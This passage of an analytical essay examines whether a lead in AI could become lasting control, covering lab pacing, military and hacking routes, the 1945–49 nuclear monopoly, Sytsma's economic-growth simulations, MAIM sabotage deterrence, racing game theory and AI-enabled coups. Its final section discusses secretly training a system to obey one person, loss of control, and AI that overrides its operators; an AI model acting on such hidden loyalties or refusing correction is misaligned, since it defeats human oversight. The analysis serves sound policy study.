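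But significant leads are now rare. In Epoch's September table, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress and well within the margin of error. If every leading company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause while they were this close, however dangerous their models became. Anthropic would also have to judge its lead without knowing what its rivals had not released, such as OpenAI's Astra in August. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, as it did with its riskier training that month.

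In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies get around this problem by coordinating the speed of progress. If two companies slow down equally, neither loses its place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta was about seven points behind Anthropic in Epoch's table, and a company in that position gains if the leaders slow down without it.

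## Could a technical lead be turned into lasting control?

Even if one developer got far ahead and its rivals couldn't copy its work in time, it would still have to turn better AI into power over people who don't want to obey it. It could try to do this with weapons, by breaking into computer systems, or by growing so rich that nobody else could compete.

### Weapons and hacking

Aschenbrenner made the military case in 2024, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. An American-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He expected automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

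But the coalition already had its guided bombs and stealth aircraft, and crews who had trained with them for years. A developer that is ahead in AI might have only the designs. It would still need to test the weapons, make them in large numbers and organise forces to use them. Without the assemblers in Billy Brown's 1999 scenario, it would have to rely on ordinary factories. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A government at war would build faster, and robots might eventually build much faster still, but existing factories would have to make the first of those robots. A leader with a four-month head start could lose it before production began.

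Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability very suddenly and undermined rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought it could do both. He imagined sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every missile launched.

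Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and the leader can stop each one with 99 percent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability it is 90 percent, leaving one chance in ten of losing a city. The leader couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate of the odds. Meanwhile the rival could build more warheads or harden its nuclear systems. Wildeford and Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*) think it could do this well enough to keep a credible deterrent. A lead of a few months seems very unlikely to be enough for such an attack.

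Hacking needs no new factories, so it is the fastest route. The attacker has to find weaknesses, get in unnoticed, reach systems that may not be connected to the internet, and keep its access until it is ready to strike. Once it does, the victim starts repairing the damage. If an attack cuts off a country's electricity for a week, the attacker gains little unless it uses that week for something else, such as wrecking the rival's AI project. Hacking may therefore be more useful for protecting a lead than for governing anyone.

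### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The best historical test of this last step is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. The monopoly didn't give the United States control of the world, but people still disagree about whether it could have.

The case that the United States could have turned its lead in atomic weapons into lasting control starts with industry. At the end of the Second World War, American factories made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and no enemy had bombed them. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to strike back at American cities. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. On this reading, the United States had few bombs partly because it chose not to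 build more. It sent most of its soldiers home and many scientists left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, whereas a government seeking domination would have kept the wartime effort going.

The opposite argument is that the American atomic monopoly was too weak to give lasting control. The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The officers expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect it to force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The monopoly didn't settle smaller disputes either. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control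 of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

Given the arsenal the United States actually had, the argument that it could not have taken control is much stronger than the argument that it could. The latter depends on an arsenal the country might have built, and even a large one would only have destroyed cities. Controlling the Soviet Union would have required an army of occupation, at a time when Americans wanted their soldiers home.

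The gap in nuclear weapons kept growing after the American monopoly ended. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200. But the Soviet Union needed only enough bombs to deter an attack. Spying helped it build them, since the Manhattan Project leaked important information, as Katzke and Futerman note. An AI leader might likewise spend most of its head start building up its forces, and a follower that is far behind could still have enough weapons to refuse its demands.

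### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might become dominant without war by growing much richer than everybody else. Sytsma cites a 2025 argument by Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, that faster growth could make a leader dominant through economic size alone.

A country with a quarter of the world economy would take about 14 years to reach nine-tenths of it if AI made its economy grow by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. Its output would have to rise from a third of everyone else's to nine times everyone else's, a 27-fold increase in the ratio.

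The other countries would have to go without similar AI for all that time. If they also reached 30 percent growth after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52 percent. If they reached it after four months, the leader's share would rise only from 25 percent to between 26 and 27 percent. So a country that merely gets the technology first would need its rivals to lag for a very long time or its own growth to keep accelerating.

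Sytsma examines when an economic lead would feed on itself instead. He says a country has a "decisive economic advantage" when its early lead keeps widening and its follower can no longer restore the balance by any policy open to it. His model has three gaps between leader and follower:

- Q is the gap in the quality of their technology.
- D is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI.
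- H is the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two are equal. Together the gaps determine Y, the gap in income. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in Q = aQ + bD

change in D = cQ + gD

change in H = kH + mY

If a is negative, the follower tends to catch up in quality. At −0.14, half of the gap would disappear every five years if nothing else affected it. The numbers g and k have the same meaning for deployment and hardware. The other three numbers measure feedback. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (b), better AI gets more use (c), and higher income pays for more hardware (m). Scarce hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, and therefore how much the leader can learn from using it.

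A lead becomes self-reinforcing in any of three ways. One is for a to be positive, which means that better AI directly speeds up the leader's AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Because Q is the logarithm of the leader's advantage, each doubling of Q squares that advantage, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold.

If a is negative, the lead can still grow through a "flywheel" between use and improvement, provided that b times c is greater than a times g. For example, if a and g are both −0.2, then b and c of 0.3 each would be enough, because 0.09 is greater than 0.04.

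When hardware is scarce, the leader has to reinvest its income quickly enough. If investment adjusts fast, the condition is that b times m exceeds a times (k + m). With a and k at −0.2, b must be above 0.2 when m is 0.1, above 0.6 when m is 0.05, and above 1.8 when m is 0.02. Sytsma considers no value of b above 1. He chose the range of m to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of national income. The $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is a little over 2 percent of American national income. On these numbers, that would be too little, and the leader would need something closer to a war economy.

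### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. He counted how often the gap was the kind that closes, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
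|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

In the remaining runs the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, which depended on the feedback.

About half of all runs ended with a hundredfold gap, but this result comes mostly from the choice of a. Sytsma drew a uniformly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an explosion, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on the flywheel. A hundredfold gap therefore appeared in nearly 80 percent of the runs with an explosion and in 5 or 6 percent of those without. If only a fifth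 of the runs had included an explosion, about a fifth of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap.

Sytsma's upper limit for a is also hard to defend. He assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after others have imitated it. He also assumed that only the leader automates its research. If the follower did so four months later, its progress would speed up too, and automation would no longer keep widening the lead. He acknowledges that no data support the ranges for b and c, which run from 0 to 1.

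He also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented it in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. Limiting the leader's sales to other countries was much less effective. Acting earlier helped. But a follower can impose such restrictions only if the leader depends on it or its allies for something important, and the country most likely to lead in AI is the one that now restricts other countries' access to chips.

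The model leaves out alliances, trade between the two economies, and AI that disobeys its owners. It also assumes that AI can do every job a person can. Sytsma's findings are best read as a list of the conditions under which a lead would grow, and the percentages are a poor guide to how likely those conditions are. He does not claim that wealth would bring control. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

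### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals who saw a decisive lead coming would have a strong reason to attack before it was complete. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state's project seemed about to give it power over the others, the others would secretly sabotage its training runs or, if necessary, destroy its data centres. Every state would know this, so none would dare to bid openly for dominance. To keep the situation stable, the three wanted states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, let others see what happens in their data centres, and build the centres far from cities.

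Under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival's AI was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such a strike to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Jason Ross Arnold objects, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that rivals' progress is harder to see than the theory's inventors admit. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could spread its training over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, and that most laboratories' security is too poor to stop a capable state from getting their information. Their reply is convincing about finding the data centres but less so about judging what the AI inside can do, since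 even specialists struggle to measure the best models and companies keep some of them unreleased. A state that relied on stolen information would also lose track of its rival's progress as soon as the rival improved its security.

Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a clear line at the point where a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They think it would take months or years to get from there to superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, the United States has hinted that it might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly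 where its limit lies. But a cyberattack that cuts off electricity is obvious to the people affected. The proposed line is much harder to see, because companies already use AI for a growing share of their research and may cross it gradually.

Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres and move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, and Sytsma's construction times support this. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Sabotage seems able to delay a rival, which may be all that a state a few months behind needs. But it has to happen before the rival finishes its model, because the rival can then store copies anywhere.

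Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection and push it towards less risky methods. This is a more modest claim than the original, since it means sabotage would slow a bid for dominance but might not prevent it.

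The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of an American nuclear response, in which case its threats would not be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without their theory. They are right that rivals would consider sabotage anyway, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal could also encourage an attack on a project that was never close to success. One reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay mentioned the less dangerous option of stealing the leader's model, which closes the gap without destroying anything.

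The threat is a serious problem for a would-be leader even if the theory is wrong in places. The more decisive its lead looks, the more reason others have to interfere. Katzke and Futerman think it could avoid a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide its progress, or if its lead was small enough that they thought they might win the race.

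### Should a country race for the advantage?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence first. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could conquer other countries and make its rule at home permanent. He considered an arms-control treaty unrealistic because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other could react. He wanted a lead of about two years to leave time for safety work, and thought a lead of two months would leave no margin. By 2026 the best Chinese models were probably within about half a year of the American ones, well short of the lead he wanted. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress had recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first.

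Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, even if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The prospect of that advantage would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to go to war to stop the project. Gaining it would probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. A country that lost control would face a system that could defeat its army. Even if control succeeded, the few people who held it could overpower everyone else in the country, which would destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

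They conclude that two well-informed states would both prefer to hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two figures, which doesn't fit their argument.) A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets 10p points on average from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9.

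This result depends on how much a state thinks it would gain by winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, however much the states trusted each other. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about this value more than about anything else. People who think the winner could control superintelligence and would use it well will set it high, while those who expect war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup will set it low.

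Katzke and Futerman want inspections to create the necessary trust, and they expect them to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That assumption is weaker in 2026, because the most advanced models are commercial products and companies can use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train the next model. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, which is much harder than counting them. This supports Aschenbrenner's fear that a country could break a treaty quickly, but it doesn't support racing when the lead is short, because by his own account a close race leaves no time for safety.

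Wildeford and Delaney describe another policy for a country that refuses to give up its lead. It could protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without clear rules.

### Taking power at home

A small group trying to rule its own country would have an easier task than a state trying to rule the world, because the group would not have to defeat a foreign nuclear arsenal and could take over its own country's existing forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would be far more likely to succeed in a coup.

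Coups often fail because people refuse to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but units of the army and the KGB would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Company leaders also depend on their staff's cooperation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Automation would make such refusals less effective. A company whose AI did most of its research could do without its researchers, and Aschenbrenner warned that robot soldiers and police could be perfectly obedient to one leader.

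The group would first need AI in important positions, which takes time because armed forces have to buy the systems, test them and learn to rely on them. But governments might do all of this openly and for ordinary reasons, so the delay would give little warning. Someone at the developer could also secretly train a system to obey them before the armed forces received it.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This would help against a coup, but somebody still has to choose the principles, and a machine that can refuse its operators is harder to correct when its own judgement is wrong. Requiring several independent people to approve any change to the system would limit any one person's control over the principles. A race makes such safeguards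 harder to set up because it rewards speed and secrecy. The measures that keep foreign spies out also keep most officials and legislators from knowing what the project is doing.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any safeguard could make superintelligence compatible with democracy. This seems too pessimistic as long as several companies have models of similar strength, because a government, a court or an opposition party could use one company's AI to check another's. A single national project would remove this protection.
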